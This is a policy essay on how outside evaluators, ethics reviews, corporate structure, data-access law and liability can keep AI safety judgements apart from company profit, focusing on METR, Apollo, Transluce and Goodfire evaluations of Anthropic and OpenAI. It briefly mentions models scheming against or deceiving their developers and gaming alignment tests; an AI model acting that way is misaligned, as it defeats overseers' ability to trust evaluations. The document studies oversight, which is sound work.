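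In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. The next year it replaced the statement with checklist questions. Unlike the Common Rule, a conference's requirements apply to company and university authors alike. But Bernstein and colleagues object that researchers write such statements at the end of a project, after choosing their data, methods and collaborators. A company can also avoid the requirement by publishing on its own website.

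Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues helped to set up in 2020, examines research proposals before they are funded. Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI must describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then comments on the proposals the institute wants to fund. The institute makes the final decision, but it releases the money only after the review is complete.

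The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking small ones, and it eventually supported every project. The changes varied in substance:

- A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers.
- A team developing AI to interpret satellite images had already planned to test it around the world, especially in Africa. The panel suggested further work on surveillance but didn't require a response.
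- A team working on sensors that detect stress in employees promised to explain the privacy protections in all its papers. This wouldn't stop an employer from buying the technology and using it without them.

In a survey of the teams seeking small grants, 58% of respondents said the ethics review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Twelve of the 35 teams didn't answer, and if the review had influenced none of them, the share would fall to roughly 40%. Some researchers had applied for the grants partly because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most of their colleagues. In interviews, researchers asked for more guidance on how to think about social risks.

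They may need it. Some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the panel began to require a plan for reducing it. Others wrote about the safety of participants in their experiments, which the IRB reviews. Like the nanoscience researchers, they tended to think of risk as something that happens in the laboratory.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. In one case, researchers who wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realised that their tool could also help someone design poisons. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel, which began work on a framework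 for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Microsoft tried this kind of review before universities did. In 2013 its research division set up a programme that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals, and Bernstein and colleagues took inspiration from it. Microsoft's review was therefore broader than that of most university boards, but its breadth doesn't show how often it led the company to give up anything profitable.

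Stanford's review depends on control of the grant, so it doesn't automatically cover a professor whose money comes straight from a company. The evaluation of the review measured researchers' opinions and promises but not the later effects of their work. The panel planned to check each project's annual grant report, which could show whether teams kept their promises. But those reports stop when the grant ends, and a company may start selling the technology years later.

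## Arrangements meant to keep safety judgements apart from profit

Stanford's review panel has influence because the grant depends on it. People who judge safety inside an AI company need some comparable power, or the company can ignore their judgements. One can check whether they have it by asking who pays them, what they can see, what they can publish and whether they can stop a release.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

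An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access to an AI company's systems and people. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. A dangerous model can also do harm before release, while only the company's own staff are using it.

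In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

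In September, Sam Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI. The agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, offer less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

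| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Information in narrow, agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; anything learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
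| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI hasn't released |

The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is the most serious of these limits. Worried employees described such models to Mills, and if Transluce found one deceiving its developers, it would have to leave that out of its public report.

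OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publishing their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted time to fix problems first. This is reasonable when the finding is a way around a safeguard, since immediate publication would help attackers. But a delay of a few weeks can also mean that an awkward finding is published only after the product it concerns has launched. Sizov's account of Anthropic's terms mentions no right to delay.

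Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Few employees are likely to report a problem that way, especially after OpenAI dismissed a colleague who attributed his firing to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

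### What Anthropic redacted

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, far more than the narrow categories in the October announcement. The work may have begun under different terms.

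Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could speed up other AI developers. Faster competitors would hurt Anthropic's sales and, if the AI race is dangerous, would be bad for everyone, so readers can't tell from the redactions alone which concern came first.

A dispute with the British Parliament comes closer to separating the two. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter, White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, which calls the material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Competitors would learn nothing from a copy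 that stayed confidential, so if Anthropic refuses again, the danger of speeding up rivals will be a weaker excuse, though the company could still fear a leak.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders need the evidence as well as the verdict because there is not yet an agreed way to measure these risks. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model does well on a company's alignment tests because it is safe or because training taught it to game them. Accountants, by contrast, can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because they agree on what sound books look like.

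METR has shown that it can disagree with a company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The terms of an earlier review were much worse, because they let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who wrote that review, report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but evaluators who know about a veto may soften a draft before anyone asks them to, much as ethics staff stop proposing what they expect a product team to refuse.

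The clearest effect of METR's work on Anthropic so far is a revised risk report. After reviewing the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version broadly as the two had discussed. There is no public evidence that an embedded evaluator has delayed or stopped a model, and OpenAI's assessors have barely started work.

### Disclosing a tie or forbidding it

Evaluators' own web pages describe quite different funding arrangements. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant free access to their models. Its donors include people at Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic, though such donations are a far weaker tie to Anthropic than a contract with it would be.

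Transluce also relies on philanthropy, and is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and desks. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy industry of evaluators needs fair pay. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

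Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might one day sell to it.

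Evaluators can disclose ties like these or refuse them. Disclosure takes little effort and lets people with rare skills keep working, but readers have to correct for the bias themselves and can't know by how much. Disclosure can also make the bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers with a financial reason to exaggerate did so more when they had to disclose it, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure also fails when people leave ties out, as many social media researchers do.

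After the scandals that brought down Arthur Andersen, the US Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. An equivalent rule for AI would bar an evaluator from taking a developer's money, and perhaps from joining its staff for some time afterwards. Such a rule may be desirable because, as Tech Policy Press points out, many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

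A ban, however, could exclude many of the few people able to evaluate the most advanced models, because they have worked for, or with, the companies that build them. Evaluators who refuse company money depend instead on donors, who have their own ideas about which dangers matter. Alternatively, developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the evaluators. The evaluators would get a proper fee, and no developer could reward a lenient one with more work.

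Even a complete ban on financial ties would leave friendships that could bias safety judgements. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. In the bargaining experiments, people's judgement shifted towards their side even when their pay didn't depend on it, which suggests that bias can remain without a financial incentive.

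Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

### Company structure and the power of investors

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Unlike Transluce, that committee can stop a release. It has this power under conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation.

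Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against other people's. This allows them to give up profit for safety, but Delaware law doesn't specify how much. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by a model couldn't sue the directors under this law for giving safety too little weight.

The conditions on OpenAI are stricter. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Taken literally, this rule forbids the calculation in the safeguard example, where a company compares the cost of a safeguard with its own losses. The foundation appoints the directors and can remove them.

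Whether the directors may consider profit depends on what they count as a safety issue. Spending another month testing a model before launch affects both safety and sales, so they could treat it as a business matter and take profit into account. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the conditions took effect, so they would mostly be checking themselves. There seems to be no public case of the committee halting a release.

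The attorneys general helped change one large decision. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, citing its talks with the two offices as one reason. The decision concerned control of the company rather than a particular model, but OpenAI's investors had a lot of money at stake.

Investors are the main reason to doubt that a company's structure can protect safety. A company that trains advanced models repeatedly needs new capital, and whoever provides it can set conditions. In 2025, SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI that could fall to $20 billion if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. The investors could influence the nonprofit's future without a seat on its board because they could withhold half the money.

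The usual example is OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The nonprofit board had full legal authority to dismiss him and no duty to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company surviving. Altman returned within five days.

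The OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023 is weaker evidence about safety than it looks. The board accused Altman of not being candid with it, but never told staff or investors that a particular model was dangerous. With clear evidence of danger, it might have kept its staff's support. But evidence about AI risk is seldom clear, and a board that can act only when everyone agrees offers little protection when it is most needed.

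### A legal right to data

Embedded evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data, so their access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To get non-public data, researchers must apply to a national regulator and explain how the data would help them study risks to society, such as harm to children's mental health. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research and publish the results free of charge.

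A platform can object that a data request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and propose other data instead, but the regulator decides. Academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta, by contrast, needed the company's approval for every study design. The regulator-led arrangement could also let researchers ask which posts teenagers saw, a question Meta excluded from its newer data-sharing project.

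The European Commission has enforced the law, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The route to non-public data opened only weeks before the fine, so it is too soon to expect many findings from it.

The main gap for AI is coverage. The act was written for social networks, online shops and search engines, so it covers a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot counts as one of these. Conversations with a chatbot are also more private than most posts, and a researcher studying emotional dependence would need to read some of them or rely on a tool like Anthropic's Clio. The right of access can't be used to stop a release, because the data exist only once people are using the product, so it is best suited to the slow harms that both companies and universities have neglected.

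### Making safety pay

On the opposing view, investors have great power and should be given a reason to use it for safety. If an accident would cost a company enough, its shareholders would want it to be careful and would push out a chief executive who cut corners.

Customers, insurers and courts could each raise that cost. Businesses may pay a provider more for a safer model, as Tsoy predicts. Insurers that pay for accidents can charge careful companies less, or refuse to cover companies that won't accept an inspection. Courts can make a company compensate people who never bought anything from it, which its customers have little reason to demand.

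Courts have the best record so far. The states' lawsuits led Meta to agree to change a profitable product and pay a large sum, but this took years and came after the harm had occurred.

Independent audits would help customers and insurers tell a safe company from one that only claims to be safe. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has founded the institute AVERI to campaign for such audits. A large customer could insist on an audit before signing a contract, much as a bank wants a survey before lending money on a house.

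A company's losses from a catastrophe are capped, so its shareholders have no financial reason to pay for the extra protection that the public would want. For these dangers, someone has to be able to stop a release for reasons other than money. The conditions on OpenAI are meant to make that possible.

Liability can also undermine embedded evaluation. An evaluator who warns a company about a danger creates a record that a plaintiff can use later, as Meta's internal research did. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to give outsiders less access, or to avoid putting the evaluators' findings in writing. Courts could reduce this problem by treating independent testing as evidence of care when the company acts on the results. Legislators could require every large developer to give evaluators access, which would also answer Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can dismiss METR.
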